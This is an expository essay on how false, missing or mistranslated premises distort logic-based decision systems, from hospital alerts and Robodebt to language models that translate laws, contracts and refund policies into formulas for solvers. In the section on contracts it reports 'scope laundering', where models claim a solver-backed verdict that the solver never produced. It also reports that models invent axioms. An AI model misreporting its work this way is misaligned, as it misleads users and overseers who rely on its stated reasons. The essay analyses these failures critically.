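A doctor who sees a mistaken alert can dismiss it and treat the patient. In interviews at the same hospital, reported in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, one clinician called false positives "tolerable" when the danger is more serious. This is reasonable when a false alarm takes a few seconds, although doctors who see too many may start to ignore real alerts. Mia couldn't dismiss her debt and would have had to pay it or find the evidence against it.

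Complaints also have to reach someone who can change the rule. Aaron and colleagues studied angry comments from doctors who had no way of knowing that the network didn't normally act on such comments. After the study, the network began sending every comment to the people who maintain the rules each day.

An appeals process offers little protection against silent failures, because the people they harm usually don't know anything has happened. The parents of a two-year-old whose doctor never saw the reminder about lead had no decision to appeal. Somebody has to look for such failures deliberately, for example by monitoring how often each alert appears.

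The same false premise can cause both kinds of error. Suppose Tom receives a $600 benefit every fortnight for a year, earns $1,300 in each of two fortnights and reports none of it. His income averages $100 a fortnight over the year, which is low enough under the simplified rule for him to keep his full benefit, so the calculation shows no debt. But his actual earnings should have reduced his benefit to zero in those two fortnights, so he owes $1,200. Because the error favors him, he is unlikely to complain about it.

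## Language models that supply the facts

People wrote the premises behind Robodebt and the hospital alerts. A language model can now write such premises by translating a policy or case description into logic, and could perhaps serve as the "input parser" that Singh's theorem prover lacks. Researchers call this translation autoformalization and have studied it extensively in mathematics. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 test it on laws, contracts and company policies, where a bad translation can lead to a wrong tax bill or a refused refund.

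### From a sentence to a verdict

Suppose a care home has the rule "Staff must not give a resident's test results to a relative unless the resident has agreed." Lena asks for her father Omar's blood test results, and Omar has told a nurse that she may have them. A typical system would handle her request in five steps:

1. The language model reads the rule and the case.
2. It chooses predicates, which are names for the properties and relations that the formulas will mention. Here they are Relative(x, y), for "x is a relative of y", Agreed(y, x), for "y has agreed that x may have y's results", and Forbidden(x, y), for "giving x the results of y is forbidden".
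3. It writes the rule and the facts of the case as formulas.
4. A solver tries to prove that giving Lena the results is forbidden.
5. The system returns the verdict, with the formulas used in the proof as its reasons.

A faithful formula for the rule is:

Relative(x, y) ∧ ¬Agreed(y, x) → Forbidden(x, y)

The table shows two ways this can go wrong, assuming the system permits whatever it can't prove forbidden.

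| Translation | What Omar agreed to | Formula for the rule | What the model records | Verdict | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Lena may have his results | As above | Agreed(Omar, Lena) | permitted | permitted |
| Lost "unless" | Lena may have his results | Relative(x, y) → Forbidden(x, y) | Agreed(Omar, Lena) | forbidden | permitted |
| Wrong predicate | Lena may visit him | As above | Agreed(Omar, Lena) | permitted | forbidden |

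Without the "unless", the solver proves in one step that Lena can't have the results because she is a relative. The formulas are consistent and the proof is correct. When the predicate is wrong, the rule is right, but the model has recorded Omar's consent to a visit as consent to share his results. The solver treats predicates as labels, so it can't detect either mistake.

A nurse who read the reasons in English would probably notice that "relatives may never have results" isn't the home's rule. But "Omar has agreed" would look fine to her unless she checked what he had agreed to.

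### Formulas that run and formulas that are faithful

A solver may be able to process a formula that doesn't mean the same as the text it was translated from. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that over 90% of translations into linear temporal logic, which includes the "always" and "eventually" of the smart home's fire property, were grammatically correct, but only 44% to 86% had the right meaning, depending on how the system dealt with ambiguity. Of the translations into a language for planning problems, 96% were grammatically correct, but only 25% to 34% had the right meaning.

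*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) describes typical faults in the formulas that language models write from text. A formula may state more than the text does, cover only the common cases, or leave out part of a sentence. Some sentences are also ambiguous, so no single formula is right.

Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, tested the whole process on 100 invented tax cases. The cases use nine sections of the US tax code, edited to remove ambiguity. Each model either calculated the tax directly or translated the law and the case into a program in Prolog, a language for logical rules. If the program failed to run or took more than ten seconds, the question counted as unanswered. In a third version, people had already translated the law, and the model translated only the case. Kordjamshidi,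 Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, list that version's results alongside the others.

| Model | Direct answer: right / wrong | Model translates law and case: right / wrong / unanswered | People translated the law: right / wrong / unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48 / 52 | 39 / 31 / 30 | 38 / 1 / 61 |
| o3 | 56 / 44 | 75 / 15 / 10 | 68 / 7 / 25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74 / 26 | 38 / 10 / 52 | 19 / 2 / 79 |
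| GPT-5 | 76 / 24 | 53 / 13 / 34 | 50 / 2 / 48 |

Translation reduced the number of wrong answers for every model, mainly because the models left many questions unanswered. Only o3 also got more answers right. Of the 70 GPT-4.1 programs that produced an answer, 31 calculated the wrong tax, so the fact that a program runs is weak evidence that the translation is faithful.

When people had translated the statutes, wrong answers across the four models fell from 69 to 12. This suggests that many of the errors came from translating the statutes. But the models also saw five similar cases that people had already translated, so the better rules may not explain the whole improvement.

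Kordjamshidi and colleagues divide the work the same way. People write the rule base, and a model translates only the case. They found that models answering directly did well partly because they had seen the test cases in training. When the numbers in the cases or the law changed, these models were less stable than systems that passed the reasoning to a solver.

These models date from 2025, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes. But tax law is an easy case in some ways, since it has exact thresholds and few words like "harm" or "respect".

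### What a contract leaves unsaid

Even a perfect translation may not contain enough facts to reach a verdict. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could decide if a clause from a real confidentiality agreement entails a given statement, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). In one example, a clause allows the recipient to use information only for the purpose for which it was disclosed. A lawyer might well conclude that the recipient may use it only for the purposes stated in the agreement, but this strictly follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure.

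The researchers relabeled 400 examples from an existing dataset by this strict standard and changed 71 of them from "entailed" to "neutral". Two annotators agreed on only 81% of labels, and most of their disagreements were about whether a conclusion needed an extra assumption. Some of a model's apparent errors may therefore come from uncertain labels.

The models did the task in three ways: answering directly, translating the text into logic and reporting what a solver would conclude, and translating it into code for the solver Z3 to check. If the code failed, the model got three chances to fix it using the error message.

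| Model | Direct answer | Model reports the result | Z3 computes the result | Code still invalid after three repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 83% | 75% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66% | 65% | 60% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68% | 64% | 45% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65% | 69% | 48% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 59% | 42% | 29% |

The first three columns of percentages show accuracy. Always answering "neutral" would have scored 48%, so judged by accuracy, the solver doesn't seem worth using for most of these models. But it made every model less likely to call a statement entailed when the clause didn't support it, which is a dangerous error. Claude made this error in 20% of examples when it answered directly and in 4% with Z3.

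Models often reported a definite result, such as "entailed", when running the solver on their own formulas gave "neutral". Wang and colleagues call this *scope laundering*. It occurred in 15% of cases for GPT and 53% for Qwen, or 29% for Qwen when they excluded invalid code. A user would see an answer that seemed to come with a formal proof, although no solver had produced one. To prevent this, the software should run the solver itself and show its output.

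The models also invented premises. One clause required only that either party return materials on request, but the translation added axioms about permissions and about obligations that survive the end of the agreement. The models had instructions to write down the background assumptions of contract law, so some additions were to be expected. But the solver treats an invented axiom exactly like one taken from the contract.

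### Repairing translations with a solver

When a proof fails, a system can send the problem back to the language model and try again. *Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement* (2024) applied this idea to ethics in Logic-Explainer, a system built on GPT-3.5. The system starts with a hypothesis about which moral norm an action violates. The model writes facts and moral principles to explain the violation and translates them into Prolog, and a solver looks for a proof. If the proof reaches the hypothesized violation, the system accepts the explanation. Otherwise the model revises it, up to a fixed number of times.

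This loop can find gaps in an argument, but a false statement can fill a gap as well as a true one. Suppose the action is "I gave Ruth penicillin" and the hypothesis is that this harmed her. The model could complete the proof by adding "penicillin harms Ruth", and the loop would then stop whether or not she is allergic.

A loop can also test the translation itself. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, send each rule on a round trip:

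1. A model translates the rule into a formula.
2. It translates the formula back into English without seeing the original rule.
3. It translates that English into a second formula.
4. A solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent.

If a rule doesn't pass, a model identifies the first step that went wrong, and the system repairs that step and repeats the ones after it. In a test on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, between 45% and 67% of the rules passed at first, depending on the model and the area of law. After up to three repairs, 79% to 86% passed.

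A round trip can easily miss an error in the first translation, which is the one that matters. If that translation drops the "unless" from the care home's rule, the first formula means "relatives may never have results". Accurate translations into English and back into logic preserve that meaning, so the two formulas match and the rule passes. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that the check can't detect an omission that appears in both formulas. A failed round trip is only indirect evidence of an error in the first formula, because the model may have made the error in a later translation.

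A small human evaluation fits this reading. One of the researchers judged 25 first formulas without knowing which had passed. Of the 14 that passed, 13 were faithful and one had a detail wrong. Of the 11 that failed, eight were also faithful and three had a detail wrong, so most failures in this sample were false alarms about the formula the system would use.

Comparing the original rule with the English in step 2 is a more direct test, because a lost "unless" is visible there. Amrollahi and colleagues did this with a smaller language model, which flagged about 16% of the rules that had passed. That model makes mistakes on legal text, so not all the flagged rules contain real errors.

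No repair method could fix 26 of the rules. Rules with exceptions were one of four recurring problems. The English version tended to restate the exception positively, and the second formula then reversed its meaning. Each rule also went through the process separately, so the check wouldn't catch an exception in another section of the law.

### What Amazon's 99% means

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a policy checker called Automated Reasoning checks. A company uploads a document, such as its refund policy, and language models translate it into rules. When the company's chatbot answers a customer, several models translate the question and answer into logic, and a solver checks whether the answer follows from the rules. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses".

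In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, the company's researchers An, Bayless and colleagues report a more precise figure of over 99% "soundness" for the checker, which is presumably what the advertisement refers to. They define soundness as the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals, so a checker that never approved anything would score 100%. This definition differs from both meanings of "sound" in logic.

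They tested it on 563 question-and-answer pairs about policy documents and ran each pair three times, which gave 1,689 decisions. The answer in the pair was correct for 1,131 of these decisions and incorrect for the other 558. Nobody had corrected the translated policies.

| Method | Wrong approvals | Correct answers approved | Soundness | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy checker, three translations must agree | 10 | 169 (15%) | 99.4% | 42% |
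| Policy checker, two of three must agree | 14 | 191 (17%) | 99.2% | 44% |
| Policy checker, one translation | 27 | 317 (28%) | 98.4% | 50% |
| Language model as judge, three verdicts must agree | 30 | 366 (32%) | 98.2% | 53% |

The version of the checker with over 99% soundness, which required three translations to agree, approved only 15% of the correct answers. Of its 179 approvals, 10 (nearly 6%) were wrong. An and colleagues defend this trade-off by pointing out that a company can revise an unapproved answer or send the customer to a human agent, while a wrong approval may cause harm. That is reasonable for a refund desk, but "99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" is a misleading description of a checker that missed 85% of the correct responses on this test.

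The solver can catch errors that language models miss. In one example, a park charges $50, with a reduced price in the low season and a 40% discount for seniors. Visitors can pay partly with credits, which cost 60 cents per dollar of admission, but using them caps the discount at 25%. A chatbot tells a senior with $35.40 that this isn't enough for a low-season visit. Without credits, the price is $35.75 after a processing fee and tax, but the solver found that buying $15 of credits lowers it to $35.34. Two Claude models asked to judge the chatbot's answer had accepted it.

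AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* explains that the solver's step is mathematically sound, but that the translation into logic "may contain errors". Approval also covers only the parts of an answer that the rules have variables for. In an example from AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, a student claims the right to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If no variable records whether a note is fake, the checker may approve the claim. It should list the fake note as untranslated, but it doesn't block answers, so the customer's software has to act on the warning.

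The checker can also guide revisions. On policies from six businesses, a language model used its feedback to rewrite unapproved answers, and the share approved rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds. The same checker judged the rewritten answers, so this isn't an independent measure of how many were right. A test on 14 questions that couldn't be answered from the documents provides better evidence. After up to ten rounds of revision, the checker had approved an answer to only one question, whereas four other methods approved answers to between 9 and 14.

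### Second translations

Amazon's checker compares three translations in about 5 to 15 seconds, and requiring agreement between them reduced its wrong approvals from 27 to 10. Jurayj and colleagues got a similar result by accepting a tax calculation only if two programs from the same model gave the same figure. GPT-4.1's wrong answers fell from 31 to 5, but its right answers also fell, from 39 to 26.

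Agreement between translations is less convincing when they tend to share mistakes. When o3 translated each tax case once, it got 15 of 100 wrong. Two of its translations agreed on a wrong figure in nine cases. If its errors had been independent, both translations would have been wrong in only about two cases, and they would rarely have given the same wrong figure.

Using different models should help, although they may have learned the same misreadings from similar training text. In the Texas study, GPT-5.2 identified the first translation as the faulty step in nearly every failure. When Claude replaced GPT-5.2 only for finding the faulty step, the share of GPT-5.2's rules that passed rose from 83% to 91% for traffic and from 79% to 95% for wildlife.

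Translating a text again also catches errors only in that text. Amazon's checker translates each question and answer several times, but compares them all with a single translation of the policy. If that translation left out an "unless", the solver will still reject the right answer, even if three models translate Lena's request perfectly.

### Citations for each fact

Amazon's tool produces a "fidelity report" that links every rule and variable to numbered statements in the source document. *ABDA-NL* (2026), a program for exploring arguments about a scenario, goes further by checking its answers to questions before showing them. Its server checks that every citation exists and every quotation matches the source. If a draft fails twice, the user sees a short notice instead of the answer.

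Such links should make invented premises easier to find, since no sentence in the contract supports the extra axioms about surviving obligations. They are less useful for finding a lost exception. The faulty formula for Omar's results would link to the right sentence, and the quotation would match, so somebody would still have to read the sentence and notice the word "unless". *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models* (2026) describes a similar limit in its own checking method, which is expected to fail if translation errors are frequent but don't show up in the source passages or the solver's messages.

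### Human sign-off

The best evidence for human review comes from Amazon's case study of an airline's refund policy. The policy begins with a rule that passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated can't get a refund. A later section lists exceptions, including passengers the airline refused to board. The model translated both passages as strict rules. When a chatbot correctly told a passenger who had been denied boarding that a refund was due, the solver reported a contradiction and pointed to the two rules.

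The solver exposed this lost exception only because the model had also translated the exception as a separate rule. If the model had skipped the later section, the solver would have found no contradiction and proved that the passenger was owed nothing.

Human reviewers spent several hours correcting the airline's rules. On 62 test questions, wrong approvals fell from two to none, and the number of correct answers approved rose from 11 to 20 out of 44. The test is small, and the reviewers had used some of the questions while making corrections. Still, the corrections improved both figures, whereas requiring more translations to agree reduced approvals of wrong and correct answers alike.

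Reviewers can't give every formula that much attention, and Wang and colleagues warn that people may trust an output too much because it looks formal. They suggest having the solver find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change a "neutral" result, and showing only those to a lawyer. In the version of Omar's case where he agreed only to a visit, the nurse would be asked just whether that agreement also covers his test results. This is much easier to answer than whether the formulas are correct, but the method works only if the model has correctly recorded that he agreed to a visit.

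### Common sense without an author

Language models can supply facts that nobody thought to write down, which could help with the lack of common sense that Moor considered the most serious objection to robot ethics. *Autoformalizing Natural Language to First-Order Logic* has a model add implicit background knowledge while it translates arguments, so that a solver can test them for fallacies. A model did something similar for the SLEEC rules, but reviewers rejected many of its suggestions.

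A system can at least ask the model about each fact in more than one way. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (2025) includes separate prompts for verifying and refuting an answer. Suppose the care home's system needs to know whether a stepdaughter counts as a relative. If the model can verify that she does and can't refute it, the system has some reason to accept it. Instead of guessing, the system can report a conflict if the model can do both, or a gap if it can do neither. Both responses come from the same model, though, so a widespread misconception could pass both tests. The care home may also have its own definition of "relative" that the model was never given.

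It can also be unclear who is responsible for a fact. In GRACE, a human adviser can give the reason for each new rule, so people know whom to ask about it. A language model can't take responsibility for a rule like this, and as *ABDA-NL* points out, two runs on the same request may produce different formulas. A language model may also write the tests. In *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026), one writes the formal policy, the questions about it and the reference translations. A high score on such data could mean only that one model translates the way another does.

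A company can restore some responsibility by recording who approved each rule and the sentence it came from. Amazon's tool already saves deployed policies as numbered versions that nobody can edit. With a record like that, the Boston hospital could have looked up when its lead-testing rule changed instead of restoring old backup tapes.

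## Where the cases differ and which checks catch which errors

The table compares where the facts in the nine cases come from and what errors in them tend to do.

| Case | Who supplies the facts | When they enter | Typical error | Pushes the verdict towards | Would anyone notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's theorem prover | The researcher | Before each proof | A fact that plays no part in the proof | Prohibition, whatever the facts | Only if someone deletes the fact and reruns the proof |
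| Olson's logic | The researcher | Before each test | A missing fact | Permission | Probably not, since a permission comes with no proof to read |
| HERA | A modeler | When building each model | Half of a causal rule missing | Depends on the principle | If a prediction fails, but not if only an intention or causal route is wrong |
| Smart home | Designers, users and sensors | At design, then in every cycle | A cost attached to the wrong thing, or an undetected fire | Inaction | A model checker can find the misplaced cost, but not the undetected fire |
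| Learned principles | Ethicists in training, staff in use | In training and with each new case | A score that is one point off | Either way | If two training cases contradict each other |
| Robots with sensors | Sensors, plus designers' labels and maps | Continuously | A wrong label or a missing hazard | Permission to attack, or failure to rescue | Often only after an accident |
| SLEEC rules | Experts for the rules, sensors for the measures | At drafting, then in use | A missing exception or a false measure | Often inaction | A solver finds many gaps in the rules but no false measures |
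| Hospital alerts and Robodebt | Clinical and tax databases | With every update | An outdated code, or a false assumption about income | Inaction (missing alerts) or false debts | False alarms and debts at once, missing alerts after years |
| Language models | A model that translates people's texts | When someone uploads a policy or asks a question | A lost exception or an invented premise | Often prohibition for a lost exception, either way for an invented premise | If someone compares the formula with the text |

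### Which way an error pushes the verdict

Olson's test permits a maxim unless a contradiction follows from it, and adding a premise never removes an existing contradiction. A missing fact therefore pushes the verdict towards permission, and an added false fact pushes it towards prohibition. Duties depend on the same test, so a knowledge base with gaps produces too few duties as well as too few prohibitions.

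Other systems act only on positive evidence, so they refuse when a fact they need is missing. The ethical governor vetoes any attack that no rule requires, and Amazon's policy checker approves only what its solver can prove. Refusing is a good default when it does little harm, as at a refund desk. But the smart home that Dennis and colleagues built also did nothing when it found no permissible action, and that left people in a fire. A designer should test the default against the principle too.

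One can often predict the effect of a missing fact from its place in the rule:

- If it is a condition for acting, the result is inaction. Patients whose amiodarone had the new code got no reminder.
- If it is a condition for a ban, the result is permission. A cemetery missing from the mission data no longer protects a funeral.
- If it is an exception to a ban, the result is prohibition. Without the "unless", Lena can't have her father's results.

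The same mistake can therefore have opposite effects in two rules. Wright and colleagues describe nine cases in which alerts mishandled how a patient takes a drug. Some alerts appeared wrongly and others failed to appear. A common cause was a list that included forms of a drug that don't act on the whole body. If a patient who only uses a skin cream counts as taking the drug, an alert for people on the drug appears needlessly, and an alert for people who should be on it fails to appear.

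When a verdict depends on a sum, an error in one number may have no effect on the verdict, or it may outweigh all the other numbers and reverse it. In the trolley problem as Lindner and colleagues model it, one person's death counts −1 and survival +1, and the five people's deaths count −5 and their survival +5. Diverting the trolley gives 5 − 1 = +4 and leaving it gives 1 − 5 = −4. If the modeler types 10 instead of 1 for the single person, the totals become −5 and +5, and the utilitarian verdict reverses. Any number below 5 would have left the verdict unchanged. An advantage of sums is that a reviewer can calculate how large an error has to be to change the verdict. In the library example, changing a guessed risk from 5% to 4% was enough to change it.

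### What each check can find

The next table compares how seven checks perform on the five kinds of error from Ruth's case. "Points to it" means the check shows that the verdict depends on an item, but not that the item is wrong.

| Check | False fact | Missing fact | Wrong case description | Wrong value | Outdated record | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency checking | sometimes | no | sometimes | sometimes | sometimes | An error that contradicts nothing else |
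| Deletion test | points to it | no | points to it | points to it | points to it | Whether a fact is true |
| Varying each fact in turn | points to it | no | points to it | points to it | points to it | Whether a fact is true; errors that matter only together |
| Model checking | sometimes | sometimes | no | sometimes | no | False input from the world; situations nobody modeled |
| Comparison with expert verdicts | sometimes | sometimes | sometimes | often | sometimes | Errors in the description that the experts receive |
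| Monitoring in use | sometimes | sometimes | sometimes | sometimes | often | Harm that nobody measures |
| Independent authorship of the facts | often | often | often | sometimes | sometimes | Errors that the authors share |

Deleting a fact and reversing it are different tests when the reasoner makes the open-world assumption. If "Ruth is allergic" is deleted, the robot doesn't know whether she is allergic, but if it is reversed, the robot takes it as a fact that she is not. Under the closed-world assumption, both have the same effect, because the robot treats a missing fact as false.

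Checking a program's answers against expert judgment requires several experts, because a single mismatch doesn't show whether the program or the expert is wrong. The four outside ethicists who took Anderson and Anderson's test disagreed with the program on three, three, four and seven of the 28 questions, but those who disagreed were never in the majority on any question.

Monitoring is the main defense against facts that go out of date. *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records* describes a comparison of six statistical methods on four clinical decision support systems. All six methods found the known malfunctions. This is encouraging, but finding a malfunction that someone has already identified is easier than deciding which of many odd-looking changes to investigate.

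It also helps to count the harm itself, not just the alerts. Prictor (2022), in *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, describes a large Korean hospital that introduced software to warn about or block dangerous prescriptions. Researchers still found nine orders above the maximum dose, which led them to an error in the program. They found no more such orders after the error was corrected. Many hospitals rely on staff to notice instead. In interviews for *Strategies used to detect and mitigate system-related errors over time*, members of an Australian health district's informatics team said they depended on clinicians to report such errors because, as one put it, "you don't have anything that can alert you".

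Independent authorship means two people write down the facts separately and compare their lists. Suppose there are 30 yes-or-no facts, and each person has a 5% chance of getting any one of them wrong. Someone working alone has a 79% chance of making at least one mistake. Two people would disagree on about three facts, which a third person could look up. The comparison misses a mistake only if both people make it, and the chance of that happening at least once is about 7%.

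This assumes that their mistakes are independent. If both copy Ruth's allergy from the same hospital record, their agreement is no further evidence that the record is correct. The method also takes a lot of work for a knowledge base of thousands of facts. A deletion test can reduce the work by showing which few facts a verdict depends on, so the second author has to recheck only those. But the second author should also list the relevant facts from scratch, since a deletion test can't find one that is missing.

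### The cost of varying the facts

Suppose a verdict may depend on 30 yes-or-no facts and each run of the reasoner takes one second.

| Facts changed at once | Runs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One | 30 | 30 seconds |
| Two | 30 × 29 ÷ 2 = 435 | 7 minutes |
| Three | 4,060 | 68 minutes |
| Every combination | 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 | 34 years |

Trying every combination is practical only for small problems. In Dennis and Fisher's emergency landing test, the aircraft had four possible landing sites, so there were only 16 combinations of available and unavailable sites.

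Changing one fact at a time takes little work, but it misses facts that can each support the verdict without the other. Suppose that in Olson's murder example, both Jan and Bob want the job over Karli. The verdict changes only if someone deletes both facts.

A quicker method for a test like Olson's is to go through the 30 facts once, deleting each in turn and putting it back only if the verdict changes to "permitted". Deleting Jan doesn't change the verdict, because Bob is still there, so Jan stays out. Deleting Bob then does change it, so Bob is put back. After 30 runs, every remaining fact is necessary to the prohibition, given the others that remain. The method works because deleting facts can never create a prohibition in this logic. It isn't reliable under the closed-world assumption, where deleting a fact can lead to new conclusions.

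A single pass finds only one such set, and there may be many others, as there were when Lindner and Möllney extracted reasons for HERA's verdicts.

Software testers use another shortcut to find faults that depend on two conditions. They choose a small set of cases that includes every pair of facts in all four combinations. Three yes-or-no facts need only four cases: no-no-no, no-yes-yes, yes-no-yes and yes-yes-no. For 30 facts, eight cases are enough. But somebody has to know the right verdict in each case, some of which will be very strange, and a wrong verdict doesn't show which pair caused it.

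### What a list of premises does for a reviewer

A reviewer who sees the premises behind a verdict can check whether each one is true, but will find it much harder to notice that one is missing. If Ruth's allergy record is blank, the list of premises would contain only her infection and the rule that penicillin cures it. Both are true, so a busy nurse might well approve the list.

The negative reasons that Lindner and Möllney extract from HERA, such as that an action does not cause a particular death, suggest a way around this. For Ruth, one would be "giving penicillin is permissible because it does not cause a severe reaction." A nurse who remembers Ruth's last reaction would object at once. Such reasons make the closed-world assumption visible, but only for consequences that the modeler thought to include.

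Complete lists soon become too long to read. With two possible deaths, the full condition for do-no-harm has eight parts, because HERA checks whether each death and each survival is bad and whether the action causes it. With 30 possible deaths, it would have 120. Lindner and Möllney shorten the list by logical importance, but they acknowledge that their method ignores what the listener knows. That knowledge matters a good deal for finding errors, because a nurse can judge whether Ruth is allergic but probably not whether a structural equation is right. It would make sense to send each premise to someone who can check it.

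None of the nine cases includes an experiment in which researchers planted false premises in convincing explanations and counted how many people found them. The available evidence is indirect and mixed. The smart home's designers failed to see what a single −1 would do in a very short model, and the SLEEC experts' manual reviews missed 20 conflicts. But these people missed the consequences of premises, which is different from failing to recognize a false premise. Doctors at the Boston hospital network recognized false premises because they knew the patient independently of the software, and their comments on alerts helped to expose dozens of broken rules. But Prictor cites estimates that clinicians disable or ignore between 49% and 96% of alerts about drug interactions, so a correct warning may get no more attention than a faulty one.

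A fairly simple experiment could test directly whether seeing the premises helps people catch errors. Researchers could give nurses a set of verdicts, some of which rest on a false or missing fact, and show half the nurses the premises and the other half only the verdicts. They should count both the errors the nurses find and the true premises they wrongly reject. Otherwise, a list of premises that only made nurses suspicious of everything would look like a success.

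### Who answers for a wrong verdict

The facts, the principle and the software often come from different people. Prictor analyzes what happens under Australian law when this goes wrong, using a hypothetical scenario adapted from an American case report.

1. A company's drug database sorts certain blood-pressure drugs into alpha-blockers, beta-blockers and drugs that do both. It lists each drug in only one group.
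2. A software engineer assumes that the drugs that do both also appear in the other two groups, and writes an alert on that basis. Nobody else tests it.
3. A patient has a heart attack and receives a drug that does both.
4. Before the patient goes home, the alert recommends a beta-blocker, because the software doesn't count the existing drug as one.
5. The clinician prescribes it. Three days later the patient dies of an overdose.

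The false premise is the engineer's belief about how someone else had sorted the drugs. The guideline that recommends beta-blockers after a heart attack is reasonable, and the database is accurate, so a consistency check on it would find nothing wrong. One test patient already taking one of the combined drugs would have exposed the error.

The patient's estate could sue the clinician for negligence. A court would weigh how likely such an error was against how hard it would have been to check the patient's medication record. The clinician could argue that respected colleagues rely on the software in the same way, but Prictor doubts any would testify that relying on it completely is competent practice. A court would probably find that the clinician had breached their duty of care. The estate or the clinician could also bring the software developer into the case. A negligence claim against the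 developer is harder because the estate would first have to establish that the developer owed the patient a duty of care, whereas a clinician's duty is well established.

Prictor concludes that the legal risk still centers on the clinician, who has to "be on guard against the very system" that is supposed to help. This seems harsh in the scenario, because the law expects the clinician to catch the error, yet the developer had not told clinicians where the rules came from, how they were tested or when they were last updated. That left the clinician little basis for judging how far to trust the software.

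A care robot that acts by itself has no clinician between the software and the patient. Dennis and Fisher would hold the developer or deployer responsible for its reasoning. That is sensible, but it doesn't settle who is responsible when the company that supplied a database and the engineer who used it each did their part correctly. Recording who approved each fact would help, but deployers would also need to name someone to check that facts from different sources mean what the rules assume. In Prictor's scenario, that person would only have needed to ask the database company how it classifies drugs that do both.
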